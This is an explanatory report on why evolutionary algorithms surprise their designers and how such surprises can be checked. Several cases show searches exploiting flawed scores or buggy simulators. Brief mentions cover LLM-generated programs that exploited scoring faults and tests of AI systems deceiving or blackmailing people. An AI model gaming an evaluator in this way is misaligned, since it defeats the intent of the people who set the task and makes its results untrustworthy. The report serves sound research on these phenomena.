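# Surprising results from evolutionary algorithms: what counts as a surprise and how to check one

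## How evolutionary algorithms work

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly copies, varies and selects candidate solutions to a problem. Engineers have used such algorithms to design antennas, circuits and robots, and biologists use them to study evolution on a computer. The results often differ from what the person who set up the search intended. In work published in 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case in a collection of 32 such stories from researchers in the field.

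Lehman and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation, and competition in which some variants do better than others. A computer can meet all three without DNA. It replicates a data structure by copying it in memory. It introduces variation by changing the copy at random (mutation) or by combining parts of two parents (crossover). Competition comes from selection, which is any process that determines which structures get copied next.

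The genome is the data that encodes a candidate, such as a string of bits, a blueprint for a robot's body or the source code of a program. The algorithm copies and varies genomes. The population is the set of genomes the algorithm is working with at one time, and a generation is one round of copying, varying and selecting. The fitness function automatically scores each candidate, and the algorithm uses the scores to select which candidates to copy. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. The evaluator is everything used to produce the score, including the fitness function and any simulator, test cases or physical device. This report distinguishes the evaluator from the fitness function because a sensible fitness function can depend on a faulty simulator.

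*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) counts evolutionary algorithms among the "black box" methods, which need a candidate's score but no information about how it was produced. They therefore suit problems where a complex simulation produces the score and nobody can write down a formula for it.

### One generation by hand

A simple evolutionary algorithm might start with four genomes of six bits each and define fitness as the number of ones. It keeps the two best genomes, copies each of them once, and flips one random bit in each copy. The copies then replace the two worst genomes.

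| Genome | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 4 | stays and gets a copy |
| 110100 | 3 | stays and gets a copy |
| 010010 | 2 | drops out |
| 001000 | 1 | drops out |

Suppose mutation flips the second bit in the copy of 101101, giving 111101, with a fitness of 5. It flips the first bit in the copy of 110100, giving 010100, with a fitness of 2. The new population is 101101, 110100, 111101 and 010100. Average fitness has risen from 2.5 to 3.5 and the best score from 4 to 5, even though one of the two mutations lowered fitness.

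The harmful flip does little damage, because 010100 now has the lowest score and drops out in the next round. In that same round, the algorithm copies 111101. A random flip in the copy has one chance in six of producing 111111 and five chances in six of lowering its fitness to 4. Because the parent stays in the population, a bad flip loses no progress, and the algorithm can mutate another copy later.

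Counting ones is a toy problem because anyone can tell in advance which string is best. In a real application, the designer knows what a high score is supposed to mean but not which genomes will get one.

The toy problem is also unusually easy for evolutionary search, which relies on the heuristic that changes to good candidates lead to better ones. That holds all the way to 111111 here, but it can fail badly on other problems. If 000000 scored 10 and every other string kept its score, the population above would still climb toward 111111, away from the best string. Mouret and Clune call problems "deceptive" when the route to the best candidates runs through poor ones.

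### Selection by competition for resources

A designer who writes a fitness function is like a horse breeder who decides which animals to mate. Some researchers have wanted something closer to natural selection, with no score. Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware in the early 1990s, is the classic platform of this kind.

Tierra's organisms are short programs that copy themselves. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray starts with a single hand-written ancestor of 80 machine instructions that only reproduces. Memory holds about 60,000 instructions, enough for at most 750 programs of that length. Random errors create variation. According to a 1992 article in the University of Delaware's Messenger, a "time slicer" divides computer time evenly among the programs, and a "reaper" removes the oldest programs or those that have made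 the most errors. Fitness in Tierra means only leaving more descendants than neighbouring programs, which a program does by copying itself quickly and with few errors.

Ray argued that under a preset fitness function, organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions", and that such selection can never be as creative as natural selection. In his own system, an ancestor whose code contained only self-replication gave rise to parasites, programs that exploit other programs to reproduce. That is decent evidence that competition alone can generate variety. A system without a preset fitness function is less useful to an engineer, who wants a particular result and has no way to specify it there.

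An evolutionary system without a fitness function can still have a designer. Ray invented a machine language of 32 instructions for Tierra because almost any mutation breaks a program written in ordinary machine code. He also wrote the virtual operating system, and he says that it and the instruction set together determine how organisms can interact.

Avida, a later platform that the computer scientist Charles Ofria helped to develop, falls between the two approaches. Its organisms also copy themselves and compete for room, but the experimenter can reward chosen tasks with extra computer time. In their account of one of Ofria's experiments, Lehman and colleagues explain that an organism that performs the tasks executes its code faster and therefore replicates faster.

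### MAP-Elites

Evolutionary algorithms with a fitness function tend to settle early on one or a few good candidates and then stop improving. MAP-Elites deals with this by keeping the best candidate found for each combination of chosen traits.

The user picks a fitness function and some traits of interest. In Mouret and Clune's running example, the candidates are robot designs, fitness is speed, and the traits include height and weight. Each trait is divided into bands to form a grid, so ten bands of height and ten of weight make 100 cells. The algorithm generates some random genomes, measures the robot each encodes, and puts it in the cell that matches its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the genome there, and measures the new robot's speed, height and weight. If the matching cell is empty, the algorithm puts the new robot there.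 Otherwise, it keeps the new robot only if it is faster than the one already in the cell, and discards the other.

Suppose the cell for tall, light robots holds one that moves at 0.8 metres per second, and a varied copy of a short, heavy robot turns out tall and light. The copy replaces the robot in the cell if it moves at 0.9 metres per second, but is discarded if it moves at 0.7. A robot that moves at only 0.2 metres per second is still kept if its cell is empty, and it can have offspring like any other.

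The method can help with deceptive problems because it keeps robots like that last one, which an ordinary algorithm would have thrown out. A mutation of that robot may turn out to be the fastest design in some distant cell, which Mouret and Clune call "goal switching". They also report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall winner than standard methods, but they published the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so that claim needs later support. An empty cell at the end of a run may mean that no robot of that height and weight can exist, or that the search failed to produce one.

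### Language models as the source of variation

In language-model-driven evolution, the candidates are programs, and a language model (a neural network that generates text and code) proposes the variations. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. To start it, the user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program that can be quite naive, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). The system then runs a loop, which *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes as follows.

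1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with several others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions on how to propose changes, and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or a research paper.
3. The language model returns an edit, which consists of a stretch of the parent's code to find and new code to put in its place.
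4. The system applies the edit and runs the resulting child program through the evaluator, which returns one or more scores. Easy tests can come first, so that weak programs drop out early. This saves a lot, since a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.
5. Promising children go back into the database with their scores and can become parents in their turn.

AlphaEvolve's database of programs uses ideas from MAP-Elites and from "island" models, in which several subpopulations evolve mostly separately. Only top-ranking, correct programs re-enter the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

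The main difference from bit-flipping is in step 3. In older work on evolving programs, people had to write the mutation rules by hand, and good rules are hard to design. A language model uses what it learned about programming to generate changes, so the variation is no longer blind. In Novikov and colleagues' example of an image classifier, the model suggests a larger network and a different training method, with reasons in prose. Selection still depends mainly on the evaluator's scores, although users can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity.

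AlphaEvolve improved on a 56-year-old record for multiplying small matrices, and similar open-source systems soon followed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three of them, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. By 2026, use of AlphaEvolve had spread well beyond the original team. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 outside mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* documents the system for developers.

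The contribution of the evolutionary part is less settled. Novikov and colleagues compared the full system with a version that gives the model the same initial program every time, and the full system did clearly better on both test problems. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, are more sceptical. They tested three other evolutionary systems on five tasks against independent sampling, where the model writes each program afresh from the task description. They compared the methods by the number of tokens used, which are the fragments of text that language models read and write. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as one fresh program, because its prompt includes earlier programs.

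After removing programs that exploited faults in the scoring, Oved and colleagues compared evolution with sampling at equal token budgets. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task, and in one of those sampling was marginally ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, evolution's advantage was 23 to 28%. The goal in that problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this task allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps making it better, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended, so these margins are lower bounds, and the main runs used only one model, GPT-5 mini. Even so, a good program from such a system is weak evidence that evolution, rather than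 the language model alone, was needed to find it.

### What the designer chooses

The main choices in designing a search are how genomes encode candidates, how copies vary, and how the evaluator scores candidates. With MAP-Elites, the designer also chooses which traits to group candidates by and how wide each band of trait values is.

The encoding determines which candidates are possible and which are a small change apart. In a direct encoding, each element of the genome specifies one part of the candidate. In an indirect encoding, one element can affect many parts, so a single mutation might lengthen every leg of a robot. There is a similar choice when the genome is a program. AlphaEvolve can evolve a solution itself, a function that constructs the solution, or a search procedure that looks for one. Bäuerle and colleagues give the example of the kissing number problem, which is to find how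 many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Experienced users found that evolving a time-limited search together with its starting points worked better than asking directly for the positions of the spheres.

The evaluator also limits which problems suit the method. AlphaEvolve needs a score that a machine can compute, which rules out tasks that depend on experiments done by hand. The score is the designer's only lasting control over the outcome, so anything it ignores can turn out in any way that the encoding permits.

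For his evolved creatures, Sims chose bodies made of connected blocks, simple neural networks to drive the joints, a simulated world with gravity and friction, and a score equal to average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search determined each body's shape and how it moved. A tall body could score well by falling over, because falling turns potential energy into speed, and that speed counted the same as walking speed.

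## Surprise as a departure from what the researcher expected

Sims's falling towers were surprising because they differed from what he had in mind when he set up the search. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", where the expectations can come from intuition, past experience or theoretical models. They stress that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Nobody could detect it by examining the towers, and someone who had already watched ten such searches end in towers would not have been surprised.

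An expectation here is what a particular person, before seeing the result, believed the algorithm would produce. It is easy to confuse with a hope. Ray hoped that Tierra would eventually grow a rich tree of digital life, but he expected to spend perhaps years tinkering first. Complex ecologies appeared the first time the program ran without crashing, and he was surprised by how soon he got what he had hoped for. Lehman and colleagues record what Sims hoped for but not what he expected. He had to change the simulation afterwards to stop creatures from scoring by falling, which suggests that he had not expected them to do so.

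### What a claim of surprise has to specify

Calling a result surprising means little unless it is compared with what someone expected. Others can check such a claim only if it specifies whose expectation failed, what the expectation was about, when the person held it, and how far the result departed from it.

Whether a result is a surprise depends on who is judging it, because a programmer, a biologist and a later reader can expect different things from the same run. It also depends on what the expectation was about. A researcher can be right about the final score but wrong about the form of the solution, which of two methods will win or, as Ray was, how long the search will take.

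The expectation also has to come before the result. People who know how an experiment ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias), so a prediction written down beforehand is better evidence of what the researcher expected than a later recollection.

The definition includes the word "significantly" but gives no threshold for the size of the departure. If the outcome is a number, researchers can compare the departure with the ordinary scatter between runs or use a numerical measure of surprise. If the outcome is a kind of behaviour, there is often no scale, and the strongest claim available is that the researcher had thought it impossible.

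### Intuition: a robot that walks without its feet

In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues presented a six-legged robot that could adapt to a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. It drew on a large repertoire of gaits that the team had evolved beforehand in a simulator with MAP-Elites. The algorithm scored each gait by its speed and sorted the gaits by the fraction of time each of the six feet touched the ground.

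One cell in the grid stood for gaits in which none of the six feet touched the ground. The team assumed this cell would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it. The video showed a robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial to let the gait settle into its rhythm, so any foot contact in the starting position did not count.

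The claim of surprise is unusually complete here. Before the run, Cully's team believed that one particular cell in the grid was impossible to fill, and the run filled it. The team had no argument for the step from "no foot touches the ground" to "the robot cannot walk". The trait measured only the feet, not the elbows. Intuitive beliefs often contain a step like this, and because nobody has written it down, nobody is likely to question it until a result contradicts it.

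The same belief proved wrong again nine years later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, describes work from 2024 in which Batra and colleagues also thought that zero foot contact could not be achieved. The account adds "Or so we thought" and compares the result with Cully's robot. By 2024, the 2018 collection had already published pictures of that elbow-walking robot and a link to the video.

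The 2024 case counts as a surprise under the definition because the result went against what the people running the experiment expected. It would hardly count if surprise depended on what the field as a whole knows. It is also weaker evidence that such searches are hard to predict, because anyone who remembered the elbow-walking robot had good reason to expect the result.

### Past experience: the arm that took five times as long

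In the mid-1990s, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control OSCAR-6, a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target point in midair. They knew from earlier runs roughly how long this took, but after they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long.

They watched the arm to find out why. A bug introduced with the modification had disabled its main motor, so the arm could not turn directly toward targets far from its starting position. Instead, it moved its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia swung the whole robot toward the target. It repeated this movement until it reached the target.

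Here the expectation came from earlier runs, which gives it two advantages over the intuition about feet. The departure can be measured, as a factor of five in training time, and the comparison shows where to look for the cause, because the simulator was what had changed since the last normal run. A newcomer who started with the modified simulator would have had no earlier training time to compare with, and might not have noticed the dead motor for some time, since the arm did eventually reach its targets.

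Past experience is limited because it only covers conditions like the earlier ones. Moriarty and Miikkulainen expected the usual training time because they believed they were running essentially the same experiment. That belief was false, although their idea of how evolution behaves on a working arm was fine.

### Theory: the Royal Road experiments

In a series of experiments from the early 1990s on genetic algorithms, the expectation came from theory. Genetic algorithms are the classic evolutionary algorithms for strings of bits, and they rely heavily on crossover between two parents. John Holland, who laid out their theory in a 1975 book, explained their power with what became known as the building-block hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, short patterns of bits that raise fitness spread through the population, and crossover combines them into longer patterns that raise it further.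 Many researchers concluded that genetic algorithms should beat hill climbing, which improves a single string by small changes, on a wide range of difficult problems. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) called this a "folk theorem" without firm theoretical grounding and set out to test it.

Mitchell and colleagues built a fitness function on which the hypothesis should hold if it holds anywhere. The genome has 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are ones and nothing otherwise. The original version also rewarded combinations, with 16 points for each completed pair of neighbouring blocks, 32 for each completed half of the string, and 64 for the whole string, for a maximum of 256. Crossover should be able to reach higher scores by joining a string with one good block to a string with another. Hill climbing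 changes one bit at a time and would have to get many bits right at once to reach the next reward, so Mitchell and colleagues wrote that it "cannot easily find high values in such a function".

The first results matched their expectations. Over 50 runs, a genetic algorithm with a population of 128 took 590 generations on average to find the best string, and 1,022 when they switched crossover off. Their hill climber never found it in 50 runs of 256,000 fitness evaluations each, and its best score was 38% of the maximum.

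#### Removing the stepping stones

Next they removed the rewards for pairs and halves, leaving only those for single blocks and for the complete string. They expected the genetic algorithm to do worse because they thought of the intermediate rewards as stepping stones. It did better, averaging 427 generations instead of 590. The difference of 163 generations is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

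Their explanation was "hitchhiking". Suppose one string completes a pair of neighbouring blocks and scores 8 + 8 + 16 = 32, while a string whose only complete block lies at the other end scores 8. Copies of the first string take over almost the whole population within a few generations, and all their other bits spread too, including zeros in incomplete blocks. The block at the other end can vanish from the population, and the algorithm then has to discover it again. Without the reward for pairs, the first string scores only 16, and its smaller advantage lets other blocks survive more often.

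Mitchell and colleagues supported this explanation with measurements. They tracked the share of the population that carried each pattern. On a typical run, the share carrying one or more of the separate blocks fell sharply, sometimes to zero, soon after a pair appeared.

#### The hill climber that won

The larger surprise came a year later, when Forrest and Mitchell tried three hill climbers on a variant of the function. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1994), Mitchell, Holland and Forrest repeated the comparison on the simplest version, R1, which rewards only the eight single blocks and has a maximum of 64. Each method had 200 runs.

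| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | not found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | not found within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |

Two of the hill climbers failed as predicted, but the third beat the genetic algorithm by a factor of ten on a problem designed to suit the genetic algorithm. Mitchell and Forrest describe the three methods in *Fitness Landscapes*. Steepest-ascent hill climbing tries every single-bit change to the current string and makes the best one if it raises the score. If no change does, the method restarts from a new random string. Next-ascent hill climbing accepts the first improvement it finds, and it also restarts when there is none. Random-mutation hill climbing, the third method, flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the new string if its score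 is equal or higher.

Accepting equal scores explains the result. Most single flips on R1 leave the score unchanged, because they fall in a block that is incomplete both before and after the flip. The first two methods reject these flips. The third accepts them, so the bits of an incomplete block drift at random until all eight happen to be ones. The method then refuses any flip that would break the block, because it would lower the score.

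One can even calculate how long this should take. Completing a single block of eight takes 301.2 evaluations on average, a little over 2⁸ = 256. Once one block is complete, an eighth of all flips land inside it and go to waste, so finding the second takes 8/7 as long. The third takes 8/6 as long, and so on up to the last, which takes eight times as long because only one flip in eight falls where it can help. Adding these up gives

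301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

evaluations, within about 6% of the observed 6,179. So a few lines of probability theory, had anyone worked through them first, would have predicted the very result that the building-block hypothesis had seemed to rule out.

#### What was wrong with the theory

Mitchell and colleagues then asked how fast a genetic algorithm would be if it did what the hypothesis describes. Their "idealized" version generates a fresh random string at every step, saves any complete block it finds, and immediately splices each new block into the saved string. It is useless in practice, since someone has to specify in advance which blocks matter, but it gives a lower bound on the number of evaluations. It needs about 2⁸ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) evaluations, or roughly 700. That is eight times faster than the formula gives for random-mutation hill climbing, ignoring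 the small difference between 256 and 301, and nearly ninety times faster than the real genetic algorithm.

The reasoning about crossover was therefore sound, except that it wrongly assumed the population would go on sampling all eight blocks independently while selection spread the good ones. Hitchhiking broke that assumption on R1 as well. Mitchell and colleagues later designed R4, a 128-bit function that adds only a small fixed increment to fitness for each new level of combination, so that no string takes over too fast. In preliminary tests of 37 runs, the genetic algorithm reached the middle levels much faster than random-mutation hill climbing and joined four blocks about twice as often. Neither method joined eight blocks within a million evaluations.

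Belding's 2001 follow-up, *Potholes on the Royal Road*, describes the building block hypothesis as still controversial, and *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) argues that it makes unacceptably strong assumptions about how fitness is distributed over genomes. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) supports crossover with theory and experiments, and extends the analysis to royal road functions. A mutation that completes one block and destroys another leaves the score unchanged, so the population can hold both versions, and crossover can then join the complementary strings. The Royal Road result is best read as refuting the prediction about simple genetic algorithms on this function. It does not show that crossover is useless, and Mitchell and Forrest conclude only that invoking the hypothesis is not enough to tell which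 problems suit a genetic algorithm.

The 1992 paper put the expectation about hill climbing in print before Forrest and Mitchell overturned it, so nobody has to rely on their memory of what they believed. Few other cases of surprise have such a record. The paper also shows why the exact scope of an expectation matters. The claim was about hill climbing in general, but the first test, which seemed to confirm it, used only one hill climber. A different rule for accepting ties reversed the outcome.

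Researchers may call a result surprising long after it has become well known. *Bandit-Based Random Mutation Hill-Climbing* (2016) introduces one such result with "Surprisingly", 23 years after Forrest and Mitchell reported it. A researcher who does this is probably warning readers that the result runs against the usual intuition, which is reasonable, but the word isn't evidence that anyone was surprised in 2016.

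### Trivial to its author, news to a specialist

The Royal Road researchers wrote the theory, made the prediction and ran the test, so there is little doubt that the failed expectation was theirs. In other cases, the person who gets a surprising result does not hold the expectation it contradicts.

Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon built Aevol, a computer model of genome evolution, to study how genes become arranged along a genome. The early results on gene order were promising but did not hold up statistically, and Knibbe's doctoral project looked likely to fail. She ran into the bioinformatician Laurent Duret and told him that the only clear signal was that genome size scaled with the mutation rate, in both the coding part and the non-coding part (the stretches without genes). "But that's trivial, isn't it?" she said. Duret answered, "The non-coding part also? But that's a scoop!"

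Duret knew that Aevol had reproduced Drake's rule, although nobody had designed the model to do so. The rule describes an observed regularity in microbes, whose genome size is inversely proportional to their mutation rate. Duret also knew of a gap in the theory. The physical chemist Manfred Eigen had shown that a high mutation rate should limit the coding part of a genome, because a long coding sequence would pick up harmful errors faster than selection could remove them. That argument does not apply to stretches without genes, and no existing model predicted that they should shrink as well.

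Genomes shrank in Aevol because the model included chromosomal rearrangements, such as large duplications and deletions, as well as single-letter changes. The chance meeting led to a more general mathematical model in which selection for genomes that can withstand such rearrangements strongly limits genome size.

Surprise can come from knowledge rather than ignorance, because almost any outcome is compatible with a vague expectation. In the Aevol case, Knibbe found the pattern unremarkable because it seemed natural that everything in the genome would scale together. Duret had a precise theoretical expectation about the coding part and knew that it did not extend to the non-coding part, so he could see that the non-coding result was new.

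Aevol produced a second example. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying populations that kept costly genes for cooperation when most others lost them. He found that these genes often overlapped with essential genes, so a mutation that removed one would damage the other. He thought this was an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature and that biologists do not yet fully understand how selection acts on them.

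In both stories, the finding nearly went unreported because the person closest to it had no theory that it contradicted. Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. That seems right, but it doesn't make them the best judges of whether a result should surprise others.

### Surprise at the outcome and surprise at the mechanism

A researcher can be surprised by what the algorithm achieved or by how the result works, and one can happen without the other. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit told two signals apart, as he had hoped, but it relied on physical effects that a human designer would not have considered. The elbow-walking robot is closer to the opposite case. The team was astonished that the algorithm had found a solution, but they understood how it worked after one look at the video.

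How a solution evolves can also be surprising. Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex features arise, and about half of their populations evolved the hardest logical function available, which checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Each successful population evolved a different program for it, ranging from 17 to 43 instructions. The team was most surprised that several of the successful lineages included mutations that lowered fitness, in two cases by half. These mutations turned out to have helped set up a later one that completed the function.

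The fitness function measures only the outcome. Researchers can spot an unexpected score or an unexpectedly slow run from the numbers, but they have to examine the candidate to find an odd mechanism behind an ordinary score. If the OSCAR-6 arm had learned its whipping movement in the usual time, Moriarty and Miikkulainen would have had no particular reason to watch it, and the dead motor would have kept distorting their experiments. Surprising mechanisms are therefore probably more common than the published cases suggest.

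### The four categories of Lehman and colleagues

Lehman and colleagues sorted their 32 anecdotes into four categories after reviewing them, and they say that the cases cluster only roughly.

| Category | What it classifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | Cases where the score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted | Sims's falling towers |
| Unintended debugging | Cases where the search reveals or exploits an unknown fault in software or hardware | The OSCAR-6 arm |
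| Exceeded experimenter expectations | Legitimate solutions that the experimenter had not considered, had thought impossible, or had expected to be cruder | The elbow-walking robot |
| Convergence with biology | Results that resemble something in nature although the medium and conditions are very different | Drake's rule in Aevol |

The categories do not all sort cases by the same criterion, so one result can easily fit two of them. The first two concern the source of the surprise, either a badly chosen score or a defect in the apparatus. The third concerns the quality of the solution, and the fourth concerns what it resembles. The OSCAR-6 arm is listed under debugging because it exposed a bug, but whipping the elbow round was also a valid way to reach the target, and nobody had thought of it. Drake's rule in Aevol resembles nature and also went beyond what existing models predicted.

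The same behaviour can also change category when the researcher's purpose changes. Cully's team wanted as many different ways of walking as possible, in case the robot broke a leg, so a gait on the elbows was welcome. If they had used zero foot contact to test whether a robot could hop, the robot could have passed by walking on its elbows, and the gait would belong with the misspecified fitness functions.

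Dharna and colleagues also had trouble sorting the newer anecdotes into distinct categories. They use five, which they call "somewhat overlapping". Much as the first two categories above separate a bad score from a faulty simulator, they distinguish flawed rewards from environments that allow too much. They consider that boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together define the task.

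The Royal Road result, which is not among the 32 anecdotes, would be hard to place in any of the four categories. The fitness function rewarded exactly what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, and the software had no known bug, but the genetic algorithm performed worse than they expected. Three of the categories don't cover that, and the fourth doesn't fit because the surprise was not a likeness to nature. The categories work well for unexpected products of evolution, but less well when the surprise is how evolution itself performs.

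## How well researchers' surprise is documented

Most of the evidence that evolutionary algorithms surprise people comes from researchers' stories about their own work. The two main collections verify and preserve those stories, but the way the organisers gathered the cases makes the collections much weaker evidence of how often surprises happen.

### How the two collections were made

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They selected a "greatest hits" collection and made the people behind each chosen submission co-authors. The resulting 32 anecdotes represent the work of more than 50 researchers, and some combine cases from several laboratories. Because the people who ran the experiments co-authored the accounts, the anecdotes are probably more accurate than the versions that had circulated at conferences, but co-authorship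 doesn't verify what the researchers expected before they saw the results.

The sequel by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 anecdotes representing over 100 researchers. Only some of the anecdotes involve evolutionary algorithms. The scientists involved recounted 16 of them for the first time. The other ten come from public interviews, publications and similar sources, and the organisers sometimes contacted the researchers for more detail. The organisers list the source of each anecdote and keep an online repository where anyone can submit new ones.

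They also left out most staged tests of whether an AI system will deceive or threaten people, and focused on behaviour that appeared while researchers were studying something else. This makes the claims of surprise more believable, because a team that designs a test for blackmail has already considered blackmail a possible result.

### From many reports to "surprise is common"

Lehman and colleagues offer "no formal proof" that digital evolution generates surprise, but they write that the diversity of the anecdotes highlights "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice". Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI". Both groups infer that surprise must be common because many experts report it.

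The reports establish at least that researchers in many laboratories, using different simulators and kinds of genome over several decades, have had results they did not expect. One well-documented case would refute the idea that an evolutionary algorithm can only produce what its designer foresaw, and dozens of cases make it hard to attribute the surprises to one careless group.

Neither collection can be used to estimate how common surprises are, because neither includes the total number of experiments run. Suppose 50 researchers each contribute one surprise. The rate would be 5% if each had run 20 experiments and 0.05% if each had run 2,000, but the published anecdotes would be the same in both cases.

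It is also unclear whether "common" refers to runs, projects or careers. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers in the field all know about the phenomenon, which suggests that most people who do this work for long enough are surprised at some point. That could easily be true even if 999 runs in every 1,000 went as planned, so the anecdotes don't help much in estimating how likely a particular run is to produce a surprise.

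Selection makes the problem worse, because a researcher had to remember a case and think it worth submitting, and the organisers then had to choose it. Each step favours striking cases over runs that went as intended, so the number of anecdotes in each category is a poor guide to how common each kind of surprise is in the field. Lehman and colleagues think that misspecified fitness functions are "likely the most common" source of surprise. They may well be right, but their view rests on their experience of the field, and counting the anecdotes would not confirm it.

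### Why surprises go unpublished

The collections also miss cases, which is the opposite error. Lehman and colleagues give several reasons why researchers fix a bug or change an experiment but rarely publish the surprise that prompted it. Many scientists regard subjective experience as outside science. The surprising result is often unrelated to the research question or gets in the way of answering it. By convention, papers also report the final successful experiments as if the team had run no others, and reviewers often penalize papers that don't.

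The overlapping genes that Antoine Frénoy found in Aevol show how easily a surprise can disappear before anyone considers publishing it. His team let the digital organisms secrete a molecule that helped all their neighbours but lowered the fitness of the organism that made it. The team first kept this penalty small so that secretion would evolve, then increased it to study how populations lose cooperative genes.

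Most populations lost the genes quickly, but some kept them. The team repeated the second stage many times from the same starting populations, and the same ones consistently kept secreting. That ruled out luck in the second stage and suggested that something in the starting genomes protected the genes.

Frénoy went through the genomes by hand and found that the surviving secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism. The two genes shared DNA letters, but the organism read the secretion gene from the opposite strand or from a shifted starting point.

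The finding that he first dismissed as an artefact was reproducible and bore directly on the research question, unlike most surprises. It still came to light only because a student examined the genomes and mentioned what he saw. A less curious student could have reported only the average rate of gene loss.

Nobody knows how many surprising results there have been. The collections undercount them because some were never published, but readers may overestimate how often they occur because there is no record of the ordinary runs. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

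### Hindsight bias in readers

Lehman and colleagues anticipate a different objection, that many of the results look obvious once explained. They attribute this to hindsight bias and ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway.

The classic evidence for this bias comes from three experiments in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. In the first, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of them read a false ending.

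Students who read that the British had won gave a British victory a probability of 57.2% on average, compared with 33.8% among those who were not told the ending. In all 24 such comparisons across the events and outcomes, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than those who were not told, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, and a surprising result in evolutionary search is by definition one that had seemed unlikely to someone.

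Learning how an event ended can be a good reason to revise one's view of it, so the first experiment alone does not prove a mistake. In the second, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome gave it 8.7 points more than those who did not.

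The third experiment most closely resembles reading about someone else's evolved robot. A reader who already knows about the elbows tries to imagine what the team believed before seeing the video, and concludes that the team should have expected the result. Lehman and colleagues' request for leeway is therefore reasonable.

Attempts to replicate the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found clear support for hindsight bias, with a standardised effect of 0.60, usually considered medium-sized. The atlas records two later attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Treating the 1975 figures as a correction for every reader and every result would be unwise.

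### What memory does to the experimenter's own report

Lehman and colleagues trust experimenters to report their own surprise, and experimenters certainly know more about it than readers do. But they gave these accounts after the fact, some of them decades later, and hindsight affects memory as well as judgement.

Fischhoff describes a fourth study that tested this directly. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had rated as extremely unlikely did occur, so their original forecasts contained plenty of surprises, but the forecasts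 they remembered contained almost none.

If researchers who use evolutionary algorithms are like these participants, they will tend to forget that a result surprised them, and the collections will contain too few surprises. Hindsight bias would then be a poor reason to dismiss the anecdotes.

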